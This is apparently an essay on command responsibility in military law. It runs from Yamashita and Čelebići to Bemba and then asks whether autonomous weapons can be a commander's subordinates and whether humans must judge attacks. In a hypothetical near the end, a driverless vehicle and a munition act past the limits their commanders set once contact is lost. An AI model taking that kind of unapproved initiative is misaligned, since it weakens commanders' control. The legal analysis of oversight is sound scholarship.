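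A duty that must be performed personally need not be important or difficult. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 257.5* (1984), the Defense Department's General Counsel has to accept court papers for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and may not redelegate the job. A machine could receive the papers, but the rule probably exists so that everyone knows who receives them. To work out whether a duty is personal, we therefore have to ask what it is for, rather than how hard it would be for a machine to perform.

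See-to-it duties also leave the duty-holder something to do. Somebody has to choose the means, check that they work and step in when they fail. A commander can give the checking to a deputy, or to a second machine that monitors the first, but then somebody has to check the deputy or the second machine. If machines cannot owe duties, the chain of checks has to end with a person, who must know enough about the machines to notice when they are failing.

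### Training, discipline and care

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander must personally judge that an attack is lawful. It is easier to say which of a commander's other duties can be delegated.

| Duty | Kind | What software could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly see-to-it | Run simulations, adapt lessons, test soldiers on the rules | Deciding what the unit must be ready for and whether it is ready; setting an example |
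| Monitoring | See-to-it | Search messages, video and weapon logs for signs of trouble | Choosing what to look for, following up warnings, checking what the software misses |
| Investigating | Mixed | Preserve records, build timelines, compare witness statements | Opening the inquiry, deciding what to believe, reporting the matter |
| Imposing punishment | Personal | Assemble the file, find similar cases, check the maximum penalty | Hearing the soldier, deciding guilt and choosing the penalty |
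| Care of troops | Mostly see-to-it | Track supplies, sleep and medical needs | Acting on the information, weighing soldiers' safety against the mission |

A simulator could have taught the sergeant what the munition's sensor misidentifies as a troop carrier, perhaps better than an officer with slides. But the US Army's regulation also requires commanding officers to "show in themselves a good example of virtue, honor, patriotism, and subordination", which no one can do on another person's behalf.

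Software could help most with monitoring, since no officer can read every message in a brigade. The law requires vigilance, and a commander who uses a good search tool may be more vigilant than one who relies on walking around. But she would become less vigilant if she took the absence of warnings as proof that nothing was wrong. After the bus incident, the investigators would also depend on the munition's records, and the commander would need someone competent to tell her whether those records were complete.

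Punishment is the clearest case of a personal duty. Article 15 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, lets commanders punish minor offences without a trial, for example with extra duties or loss of pay. Most commanders cannot delegate this power. Only those with authority to convene a general court-martial, and generals or admirals in command, may delegate it, and only to a principal assistant if the service's regulations allow it. The US Army also forbids the senior commander of an installation to delegate the power to convene general courts-martial. A civilian official who runs an installation in place of a senior commander takes over the roles and responsibilities of the post but not command authority or powers under the Uniform Code.

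If the Army will not give these powers to its own senior civilians, it could hardly give them to software under the present rules. A program could still recommend a penalty, but a busy commander might sign whatever it recommends without exercising any judgement.

It is less clear whether commanders can delegate the care of troops. The duty to safeguard soldiers' welfare requires "all necessary and proper measures", which sounds like a duty to make sure that soldiers are cared for. This suggests that the services, which Moreau reports call the duty to protect soldiers "non-delegable", mean the term in the tort sense, which allows medics, cooks and software to do the work. In tort, an army may owe even less than a non-delegable duty. The UK Supreme Court, discussing an earlier claim, agreed that the Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital's negligence towards service families, because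 it had only arranged their treatment and had not undertaken to provide it.

But some of this care is personal. By custom, commanders write to the families of soldiers who die under their command. Software could write a more graceful letter than most officers, but parents who learned that a machine had written it would probably feel that the commander still owed them a letter.

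## When is a commander punished for the crimes of subordinates?

A commander who fails to supervise her troops may lose her post, and under the doctrine of command responsibility a court can sometimes imprison her for their crimes. The doctrine covers crimes that she neither ordered nor took part in, so it is separate from her liability for her own unlawful attacks. Courts and treaty negotiators developed its conditions over most of the twentieth century, and lawyers still disagree about what the commander is guilty of.

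### The general and the captain

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, one of the conditions for an armed force to have the rights of a lawful belligerent was that it be "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates." The regulations attached no penalty to this condition, but in 1946 it became part of the legal case for hanging a general.

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, days before American forces landed. Over the following months his troops killed huge numbers of civilians and prisoners. American prosecutors listed the troops' crimes in 123 items, the first of which was a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, with more than 25,000 victims. They charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops, but did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or known of them. Five American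 officers heard 286 witnesses, found that the crimes were widespread and that he had not controlled his troops effectively, and sentenced him to death.

Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court declined to review the evidence, but it examined whether the military commission was lawful, whether its procedure had broken any law, and whether the charge described a violation of the law of war. The majority ruled against Yamashita on every point. On the charge, Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the law of war exists to protect civilians and prisoners, and that it would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect their protection without being punished. He concluded that commanders have a duty to take the protective measures that are within their power and appropriate in the circumstances. He cited the Hague phrase as evidence that the law already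 recognised this duty.

Two justices dissented. Justice Murphy thought the Hague phrase had no bearing on the case, and cited authorities who took "responsible" to mean answerable to a higher authority. He also objected that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and then charged him with losing control of his men. He saw no precedent for such a charge without proof that the commander knew of the atrocities or was directly connected with them, and he warned that no one in command, "from sergeant to general", could escape its implications. Justice Rutledge agreed and added that the trial had been unfair. The commission had admitted hearsay, and the defence got no extra time after the prosecution served 59 of the 123 items on the day the trial opened. The Army hanged Yamashita in February 1946.

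The U.S. Army treated one of its own officers, Captain Ernest Medina, differently. In March 1968 soldiers from his company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam while he was close by and in radio contact. At his court-martial in 1971 the military judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, instructed the panel that a commander is responsible if he actually knows that his troops are committing or about to commit a war crime and wrongfully fails to take reasonable steps to stop them. Being nearby was not enough to prove that Medina knew. The panel acquitted him after about an hour.

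Howard's instruction was narrower than the Army's own 1956 field manual, which also covered a commander who "should have had knowledge, through reports received by him or through other means". This may be partly because Medina was charged with manslaughter under American military law, not with a crime under the law of war. But Yamashita's judges probably could not have convicted him under Howard's instruction, because nobody had alleged that he knew of the crimes.

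### From Article 86 to the Čelebići camp

Additional Protocol I of 1977 was the first treaty to define command responsibility. Article 86 does not absolve superiors of responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that he was committing or about to commit it, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power. The negotiators rejected a broader "should have known" test. Article 87 lists the commander's duties but defines no crime.

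The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied these ideas in its leading case, about a prison camp near Čelebići in central Bosnia. Guards there murdered and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), a summary that the presiding judge read in court, the trial judges convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, of crimes that his subordinates had committed. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who prosecutors said had authority over the camp while he coordinated forces in the area. The appeal judges upheld both results.

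In its full judgment, the ICTY (2001) held that a commander without formal authority can be responsible for subordinates' crimes if he has effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent crimes or punish the people who commit them. Mucić argued that he had no formal authority, but he controlled the guards, arranged transfers and could release prisoners. His own lawyers had said that discipline was much better when he was in the camp, which probably weakened his defence. Even his kindnesses to detainees counted as evidence of his power. Delalić was acquitted because he had influence but not effective control.

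The prosecutors also wanted a ruling that commanders have a duty to find out what their troops are doing, and that a serious breach of this duty can count as the knowledge the crime requires. The appeal judges refused. They held that a commander who sets up no monitoring system may deserve military discipline but is not necessarily a criminal. Under the tribunal's statute, a superior must have known or "had reason to know" of the crimes, and the judges took this to mean that information was available that would have put him on notice. Quite general information, such as a report that soldiers have a violent character or were drinking before a mission, may be enough, even if the superior never read it.

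The judges argued that this was consistent with Yamashita's case, because atrocities so widespread and lasting almost eleven months must have put him on notice. That inference seems hasty because, according to Murphy, most of the alleged atrocities happened during the campaign on Luzon in early 1945, when the Japanese command was falling apart.

### The elements today

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains its own version of the doctrine. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) identifies three elements common to every version: a superior-subordinate relationship, actual or constructive knowledge of the crimes (constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing), and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. The details differ between the two courts.

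| Element | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC, for military commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying crime | By a subordinate | By forces under the commander |
| Relationship | Effective control | Effective command or authority, and control |
| Knowledge | Knew or had reason to know | Knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |
| Failure | No necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish | Not all such measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the competent authorities |
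| Causal link | None required | Crimes must result from a failure to exercise control properly |

Suppose some of the brigade's soldiers are guarding prisoners at a farm, and two of them shoot a captured driver. Killing a prisoner is a war crime, so there is an underlying crime. The brigade commander can give the guards orders, replace them and have them arrested, so she has effective control. A liaison officer from an allied army, whose advice the guards usually follow, has influence over them but not effective control.

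Whether the commander had the required knowledge depends on what information reached her. If the guards' captain told her that they were planning to shoot someone, she knew. If she never opened a report on her desk that described the guards as drunk on duty and threatening prisoners, she still had reason to know, because the information was available to her.

The two standards diverge if there was no report because she had never asked for one and had not enquired about the prisoners in three weeks. The Yugoslavia tribunal would probably have called this neglect and left it to her army to deal with, unless she had deliberately avoided finding out. The ICC could convict her if a competent commander in her position would have found out. The gap may be narrower in practice than the wording suggests. The Čelebići judges saw no material difference between their standard and the "should have known"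 of some post-war trials, provided that general warning signs trigger a duty to inquire. However, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tribunal's appeal judges later reversed a trial chamber in the *Blaškić* case for treating the two phrases as equivalent. The appeal judges rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and held that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough.

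Finally, whether she is punished depends on what she did. If she had warning, she could have replaced the guards or moved the prisoners. If she learned of the shooting only afterwards, she had to have the two soldiers arrested or pass the case to the military police. She could not ignore a warning and make up for it later with a court-martial. A guide by the Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes, explains that superiors may not treat preventing and punishing crimes as alternatives.

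### What a distant commander must do

Unlike the brigade commander, who could drive to the farm, Jean-Pierre Bemba was in a different country from his troops. He led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a Congolese rebel force, and in October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to support its president. They murdered and raped civilians there, and pillaged, until March 2003. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) records that the trial judges convicted him in March 2016, as a person effectively acting as a military commander, and later sentenced him to 18 years.

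Bemba set up inquiries, held a court-martial, gave his troops a speech about their conduct, and wrote to a United Nations representative and the president of a human rights federation. The trial judges found these measures inadequate and thought he had taken them mainly to restore the MLC's image. They thought he could have done much more, since he controlled the force's money and discipline and could order it home.

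In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority of the ICC (2018) accepted that he had some power to investigate, but held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops abroad. One witness had explained that Congolese investigators needed local colleagues to find addresses, speak the language and approach people. The majority also set out more general limits:

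- A commander need not take every conceivable measure. She may weigh the effect on military operations and choose the least disruptive measure that she can reasonably expect to work.
- Judges must identify what a reasonably diligent commander would have done at the time, instead of listing possibilities with hindsight. The trial judges had faulted Bemba for not moving his troops away from civilians, but the prosecution had never told him that he would have to answer this point.
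- A wish to protect the reputation of one's troops does not make a measure inadequate, though the commander must act in good faith.
- If a commander sets up an independent inquiry, its failings count against her only if they were serious, she knew of them, and she had both the practical means and the authority to correct them.

The limit on inquiries treats investigation as a see-to-it duty. Bemba could have others investigate, and he was not automatically responsible for how well they did it. But a commander who knows an inquiry is failing and can fix it has to act.

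Critics thought the majority had demanded too little of commanders. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argued that the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 call for high expectations, and that the majority had set quite a low standard. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warned that general distinctions based on location would let remote commanders shirk their duties, and pointed out that the trial judges had considered Bemba's location. Its companion piece, *Making sense of command responsibility*, found serious problems in the trial judgment too.

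The majority held that a court must work out what the particular commander could have done from where he was, which is reasonable. It did not hold that distance is a defence. Its argument about numbers is weaker. It first ruled that many of the proven crimes fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It then reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been enough to stop 20. But in 2002 Bemba had to respond to the reports reaching him, not to the crimes a prosecutor would charge correctly years later.

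### Murder or neglect?

A brigade commander convicted over the driver's death could be guilty either of murder or of failing to supervise the people who murdered him. The officers who condemned Yamashita thought it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, and the Supreme Court described the charge as a breach of duty. But the officers still sentenced him to death, as they might have sentenced a murderer.

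The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška made this objection in *The Shadow Side of Command Responsibility* (2001). As Spadaro explains, critics such as Damaška see a gap between a superior's blame for merely failing to act and the crime she is held responsible for. A careless brigade commander did something wrong, but she did not want the driver dead. Convicting her of murder puts her in the same category as the soldiers who shot him.

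Darryl Robinson, a Canadian scholar of international criminal law, found a contradiction in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law. Criminal law is supposed to hold people guilty only of crimes to which they contributed, but the tribunal convicted superiors of their subordinates' crimes without asking whether the superior's failure had made any difference. If the brigade commander first hears of the shooting a day later and covers it up, she cannot have contributed to it. Robinson would require a contribution, as Article 28 seems to do. The other solution is to hold the superior guilty of a different offence, dereliction of duty.

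Several later decisions of the Yugoslavia tribunal took the second approach. In *Krnojelac* (2003), the appeal judges held that a superior is charged with failing in his duty to exercise control, not with his subordinates' crimes. The trial judges in *Halilović* (2005) held that a commander does not share the responsibility of the soldiers who committed the crime. In *Orić* (2006), the trial judges sentenced a commander to only two years in prison for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of detainees, though he won his appeal.

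The ICC's statute is harder to read this way. Article 28 makes the commander responsible "for crimes" committed by the forces, and the trial judges found Bemba guilty of murder, rape and pillaging. Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges still take the superior to be responsible for the subordinates' crimes. Under German law, a commander who knowingly lets subordinates commit a crime is punished as if she had committed it, while one who fails to supervise them properly commits a separate and much less serious offence. This seems the most sensible arrangement, since a commander who hears of a planned killing and lets it go ahead is much closer to being a participant than one who never asks for reports.

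On the dereliction reading, commanders are punished for failing in the duties of their role, so only someone with that role can commit the offence. A clerk at brigade headquarters might read the report about the drunken guards and put it back on the pile. He would know as much as the commander and do just as little, but he would not be guilty, because controlling the guards was never his responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) describes the commander as standing in for the state and so becoming the "guarantor" of the law of armed conflict. Mucić's case shows that a person can have this role without being appointed to it. His duty came from his power over the guards and the camp, much as Moreau derives an officer's duty to her soldiers from her power over them.

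The duty also matters if the commander is convicted of murder, because the law does not normally punish people for failing to stop other people's crimes. But in that case the duty only connects her to the killing, whereas if she is convicted of dereliction, her failure as a commander is itself the crime.

The doctrine punishes only some of a commander's failures. If the brigade commander never asks about her prisoners and the guards happen to treat them decently, she has neglected her duty as badly as if the guards had abused them, but no court can convict her under this doctrine. A conviction requires a crime committed by a subordinate, which is why lawyers argue about whether a weapon could be a subordinate.

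## Can a machine be a commander's subordinate?

If the munition counts as the brigade commander's subordinate, a court might hold her responsible for the strike on the bus, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal held Mucić responsible for his guards. If it doesn't, there is little basis for command responsibility, because the sergeant launched the weapon on a valid order and didn't know it would hit civilians. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias think an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate. Spadaro, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thinks it cannot, and they disagree about almost every element of the doctrine.

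Buchan and Tsagourias write about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that find and attack targets inside computer networks. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm that destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while showing the staff false readings. They turned to command responsibility because ordinary criminal charges are hard to apply when such weapons are used. A commander who sends one into a changing environment, where it chooses its own targets, may neither intend a crime nor know that one will happen. The same may be true of a commander who launched the munition, since it also chose its target after launch.

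### Control over a person or over a tool

The doctrine requires effective control, which Buchan and Tsagourias argue a commander can have over a weapon. She can give it orders, restrict its targets, area and hours, watch what it does and withdraw it. Like a soldier, the weapon makes its own decisions within limits she sets. In their view, the only difference is that she controls soldiers through personal contact and institutions, and weapons through technology.

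The ICC trial judges in the Bemba case listed ten signs of effective control, and Buchan and Tsagourias think most of them apply to weapons. Spadaro thinks the list mainly describes relations between people, such as whether the superior can promote and discipline troops and whether the superior represents the ideology they follow. The signs that do apply to a munition, such as the power to withdraw it, apply to every other weapon too, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. Spadaro also points out that Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control.

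Spadaro has the stronger argument about the text. Her comparison with other weapons is less convincing, because a howitzer does not choose between a bus and a troop carrier. Commanders have to supervise soldiers, rather than just point them at the enemy, because soldiers make choices that the commander won't see, and the munition makes such choices too.

The opposing view has a different problem, because its doctrine would cover closely supervised weapons but not the most autonomous ones. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control may fail when a weapon works too fast for anyone to intervene, or is out of contact, as Stuxnet was inside Natanz's isolated network. A weapon that pursued a goal of its own would be outside anyone's command. They add that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon that she cannot control, predict or test. That is true, but using one would be a mistake in the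 decision to launch, which the rules on precautions already cover without treating the weapon as a subordinate.

### A crime without a guilty mind

Command responsibility also requires an underlying crime, and most crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. For example, attacking civilians is a war crime under the ICC's statute only if the attacker does it intentionally.

Buchan and Tsagourias take seriously the possibility that a weapon can have the required mental state. The statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A weapon can register that a target is present and that an attack will destroy it. But even if the munition had a mind, it would have lacked the required knowledge in the case of the bus, because it had mistakenly classified the bus as a troop carrier.

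They prefer to say that the prohibited act is enough. If a soldier kills civilians while severely mentally ill, a court may excuse him, but his commander can still be liable for letting it happen. They also argue that a commander has to step in before a crime is complete, often without knowing who is about to commit it, so her duty cannot depend on proof of anyone's state of mind. This fits their view that the commander's own offence is dereliction of duty.

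Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional. Soldiers can normally form a guilty intention, which machines never can, so she would require every element of the subordinate's crime to be present.

A comparison with human error supports her. If a gun crew had honestly mistaken the bus for a troop carrier and fired, they would not have committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so their commander could not be held responsible for that crime. If the act alone were enough, she could be prosecuted for any civilian deaths that her troops caused by mistake and that she should have foreseen. If that rule applied only to machines, she would face more legal risk from a munition's error than from the same error by a soldier. Legislators might have good reasons to want either rule, but both would go well beyond the crimes that courts have punished so far.

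### Warning signs

The commander must also have known of the crime, although at the ICC it is enough that she should have known. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that she knows if the weapon reports each target before attacking and she sees a civilian one on the list. If the reports are unintelligible, or arrive nanoseconds before the strike, she probably doesn't. But she cannot plead that she never understood the technology, and she must question the weapon's reports. She should also act on warnings from other sources, such as an exercise in which the weapon mistook a civilian target for a military one, or a press report of a defect. Failing to install an available update that improves target recognition could also count against her.

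Other writers doubt that commanders will get enough warning. Malik and colleagues argue that knowing a system's documented capabilities does not mean a commander should have known what it would do, and that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before harm occurs. An article in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* questions whether it is fair to apply the traditional doctrine to commanders who use AI-enabled weapons, because it is unclear what they can reasonably foresee.

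Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, go further and call the "should have known" standard impossible to meet when AI systems perform various tasks across a mission. They would replace it with a standard of "reasonability". States would have to teach commanders where, and at what risk, they may use each system, and the training would have to be widespread enough for fellow officers to judge whether a commander had acted reasonably. This is a good point, because a court needs a shared practice to compare her with. Any experienced officer can say what a competent commander does about drunken guards, but not what she should do about a munition whose sensor hardly anyone understands.

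"Impossible" is too strong a word for the bus case, because the commander did not have to predict the moment of the dive. If tests had shown that the sensor confuses buses with troop carriers, and she knew that buses might use the road, she had a more specific warning than a report of soldiers drinking before a mission, which the Čelebići judges thought could be enough. A bare error rate would be less specific, because every weapon and every soldier makes some mistakes, and the rate does not link them to this road on this morning. The claim of impossibility is more plausible for groups of machines that react to one another, because they may fail in ways that nobody saw in testing.

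### Withdrawing a weapon and punishing a soldier

A commander can do much to prevent a weapon's crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias say she should make sure it has passed its tests, protect it from tampering, limit where and when it operates, and recode it or switch it off if it goes wrong. If it is loose in an enemy network and she can no longer control it, she may even have to warn the enemy about it.

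For a commander's duty after a crime, the argument relies on the word "repress" in the Rome Statute, which the trial judges in Bemba's case took to include restraining and holding back. On this reading, a commander can repress a weapon's crimes by having the defect repaired or by taking the weapon out of service. The argument would extend this duty to a new commander who takes over a weapon with a bad record, although international courts have refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took charge.

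Spadaro objects that a commander has no disciplinary power over a munition and cannot refer it to a prosecutor. In her view, a superior who could never carry out these duties has no effective control, so the weapon is not a subordinate. She considers the comparison with companies, which some countries punish, but reprogramming a weapon affects nobody the way taking away a company's licence affects its managers and owners.

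Her last step does not seem to follow, because the Yugoslavia tribunal required the ability to prevent *or* punish, and the brigade commander could have prevented the strike. Whether repair is an adequate substitute for punishment depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to prevent further crimes, repair may work better, since the army can install a corrected target profile in every munition of that type, while one soldier's prison sentence may not deter another. But the passengers' families would probably not feel that correcting the software had given them justice.

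### Orders that leave the method open

The best reason to treat machines as subordinates is that many armies already command people in a way that could extend to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the limits, and leaves subordinates to choose the method. She might tell a captain to keep enemy armour out of a valley until dark, and he might block the road, blow up a bridge or lay an ambush. The approach goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's philosophy of command. If commanders can command captains without steering them minute by minute, it seems odd to say that they cannot command machines the same way.

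Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer, makes this case in The Strategy Bridge, a military affairs website. He argues that soldiers and "warbots" both need some autonomy, which commanders can raise or lower to suit the mission. Air defence crews already use such settings. "Weapons hold" lets them fire only when fired upon, "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as enemy, and "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly.

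Michelson imagines an AI-enabled helicopter that kills dozens of civilians by mistake, and compares this to the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which an American gunship with a human crew killed 42 people. The American military disciplined sixteen people over Kunduz but prosecuted none. A military investigation like the one after Kunduz could establish whether the commander, the training or the equipment was at fault for the helicopter's mistake. This shows that armies can investigate a machine's mistakes, but not that command responsibility fits them.

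Another argument for applying the doctrine to machines is that exempting them would create a bad incentive. If the commander had sent a platoon into the valley, ignored warnings about its conduct and let it commit a massacre, the doctrine would apply to her. If she could avoid that risk by sending machines, the law would encourage her to replace soldiers who might have objected.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies mission command directly to robots. Devitt (2023), under the same title, had already used the phrase for a scheme in which people authorise a machine's actions in advance. In the 2026 paper's invented example, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The commander gives it a spoken order, chooses one of the three routes it proposes, and tells it to report with a recommendation if a detour will add more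 than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as the disciplined initiative a commander would expect from a human. They conclude that machines can meet most principles of mission command, at least within limits. The exception is mutual trust, because a vehicle cannot trust its commander, even if she has confidence in it. They would give robots the equivalent of a rank but leave accountability with humans.

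The example suits their argument because the vehicle was being used to save a life. If the munition had lost contact and searched slightly outside its assigned area because it decided that the commander's purpose justified it, few people would praise its initiative. A commander can reasonably leave much more to the ambulance, because stopping whenever its radio fails may let the patient die, while a munition that stops searching usually just lets a target escape.

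### Who trained the weapon?

A commander's trust in her captains depends partly on having trained them. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, starts from the claim that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems, because no amount of training can guarantee what they will decide in battle. Armies may use them lawfully because training and responsible command give enough confidence that they will follow the law. Corn would accept autonomous weapons given similar confidence, but a field commander can do almost nothing to shape their behavior. He compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent into combat straight from initial training. Even that soldier starts to learn the unit's standards on arrival, whereas the weapon is fully developed before the commander receives it.

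Much of the commander's duty to prepare her forces therefore shifts to the people who specify, test and certify the weapon. Corn wants them to define its task and purpose precisely, so that lawyers can review it for that use and commanders know where they may use it. Armies already try to match units to missions, for example by keeping troops trained only for intense combat out of peacekeeping. Corn would also make the officials who approve a weapon criminally responsible for violations they should have foreseen. Jenks and Roff propose much the same thing, which they call "acquisition accountability".

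Corn would demand more confidence in a weapon than in a soldier, partly because a person's flaws can stay hidden until it is too late. He cites Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who murdered sixteen Afghan villagers in 2012. He argues that engineers can examine software in advance and find its faults. His argument was too optimistic about systems that learn from data, which, as Spadaro notes, may give no explanation of their outputs. But nobody can test a sergeant's character the way engineers can test a munition's sensor on ten thousand pictures of buses.

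Corn admits that command responsibility, as it stands, cannot cover procurement officials, because they rarely command anyone. Spadaro opposes extending the doctrine. She fears that, if no subordinate had to be guilty, whoever was nominally in control would be punished, whether or not they were at fault. Corn's proposal partly avoids this danger because it covers only foreseeable failures, but a separate offence for officials who carelessly approve weapons would be clearer.

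The commander would still have duties. She would be mostly at fault if she used the munition on a bus route when officials had approved it only for empty desert. If officials had tested it only on tanks and then approved it for roads with civilian traffic, the fault would be mostly theirs.

Corn also suspects that many commanders will not want such weapons. Mission command depends on trust that commanders and subordinates build by working together, and a commander who cannot influence how a weapon reasons may prefer to send a soldier.

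### Understanding, refusing and being punished

A commander who tells a patrol to stop enemy armour in the valley doesn't need to add that buses are not armour, because soldiers can understand the order. The munition has only a target profile, so somebody has to consider buses in advance. This difference matters most to the commander's duties to take precautions and give clear orders. It is shrinking because newer AI systems can interpret spoken instructions, but she would need to know how reliably a system does so before she left anything unsaid.

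Soldiers can also refuse orders. At My Lai some of Medina's men would not shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. Programmers can give a weapon a list of protected targets, as Buchan and Tsagourias recommend, but they work for the same army and can change the list on its orders. Losing the possibility of refusal matters most when the commander is the criminal, because her own supervision won't protect anyone from her. The loss doesn't excuse a commander from supervising, either. Soldiers' disobedience is evidence that their commander lacks effective control, but a munition that strikes the wrong vehicle is still carrying out her order.

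Whether a machine can be punished matters to the commander's duty to discipline offenders. It has little bearing on her duties to test, monitor and plan, because she can do all three for equipment that cannot be tried in court.

Thinking of a machine as a loyal subordinate may even be dangerous. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, and soldiers who conclude that it has grown fond of him. That mistake is harmless, but a commander who thought a munition shared her concern for civilians might not check the road for them.

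### The people who operate the weapons

The doctrine applies as usual to a commander's human subordinates, even when they use an autonomous weapon. If the sergeant deliberately moves the munition's search area to a road full of refugees, he commits a war crime. If the commander knew of his plan and let him carry it out, she is responsible too.

It is harder to hold the commander criminally liable when the operator is innocent. As Spadaro explains, if the weapon's autonomy means that the sergeant lacks a guilty mind, there is no crime for which his superior can be responsible. The first malfunction may therefore leave both of them free of criminal liability, but it puts them on notice. If the sergeant later commits a crime by using the faulty weapon, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent it. To avoid this, she might have to withdraw the weapon until it is repaired.

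This second chance to convict may be smaller than it looks. For most war crimes the ICC requires intent and knowledge, which its appeal judges have read as virtual certainty that the harm will occur. If the sensor mistakes one bus in twenty for a troop carrier, the sergeant can launch again while far from certain that civilians will die. Some offences require less, so the result may depend on which offence the prosecutor can charge.

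Spadaro nevertheless finds the doctrine useful for working out what commanders must do. Courts have said that preventing crimes can include training troops, issuing orders and obtaining reports. For autonomous weapons, she takes this to mean that operators must learn how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. The commander must understand it well enough to tell whether the operators are using it lawfully. The commander can also limit its autonomy and where and when it operates, and needs reports on its attacks to detect faults. These precautions make sense even if nobody commits a crime.

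Decision-support systems raise the same issue because they also leave the commander with human subordinates to supervise. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that commanders must exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI that they did not build. In the strict legal sense, the commander's subordinates are the officers who accept or reject the recommendations, not the software. If she learned that these officers were knowingly approving strikes on civilians, she would have to stop them or risk conviction for their crimes. If she learned only that they were approving targets without reading the files, she would still have a duty to stop them, but a court could not convict her under the doctrine of command responsibility unless one of those approvals was itself a crime.

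## Does the law require a human to judge an attack?

An officer who approves targets without reading the files has done something wrong, but which rule he has broken depends on what the law requires. If it only requires his army to ensure that its attacks are lawful, a reliable program could do most of the checking for him. If it requires a person to judge each attack, he has failed in his duty even if everything he approved turns out to be a lawful target, such as a tank.

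### The people named in Article 57

The law of armed conflict mostly addresses states. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* identifies Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as one of the few provisions that imply a human decision-maker. But the article assigns only some precautions, such as verifying the target, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also requires "constant care" to spare civilians and the cancellation of any attack that turns out to be unlawful, without specifying who is responsible for either. A lawyer could therefore argue that people must plan an attack but a machine may cancel it. The negotiators who finished the text in 1977 probably never considered that possibility.

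Someone also has to decide how much harm to civilians is excessive. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign proposed a "reasonable military commander" standard. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian lives the same way, but thought reasonable commanders would often agree that an attack was clearly disproportionate. In Galić's case in 2003, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

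Courts assess a real commander by comparison with an imaginary "reasonable commander". Suppose a munition strikes a tank beside an occupied house and nobody considered the house, but a reasonable commander with the same information would have approved the strike. The English dockers' case suggests that someone has broken the law, because in that case it did not matter whether the decision was right. A court that considered only what the attacker could have expected would probably find that nobody had.

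### The ICRC's reading

In its position paper, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through what people decide and do. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

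With an autonomous weapon, that judgement has to come before the weapon starts searching, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, not when it finds a target, though it admits that lawyers disagree about this. Its best precedent is a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

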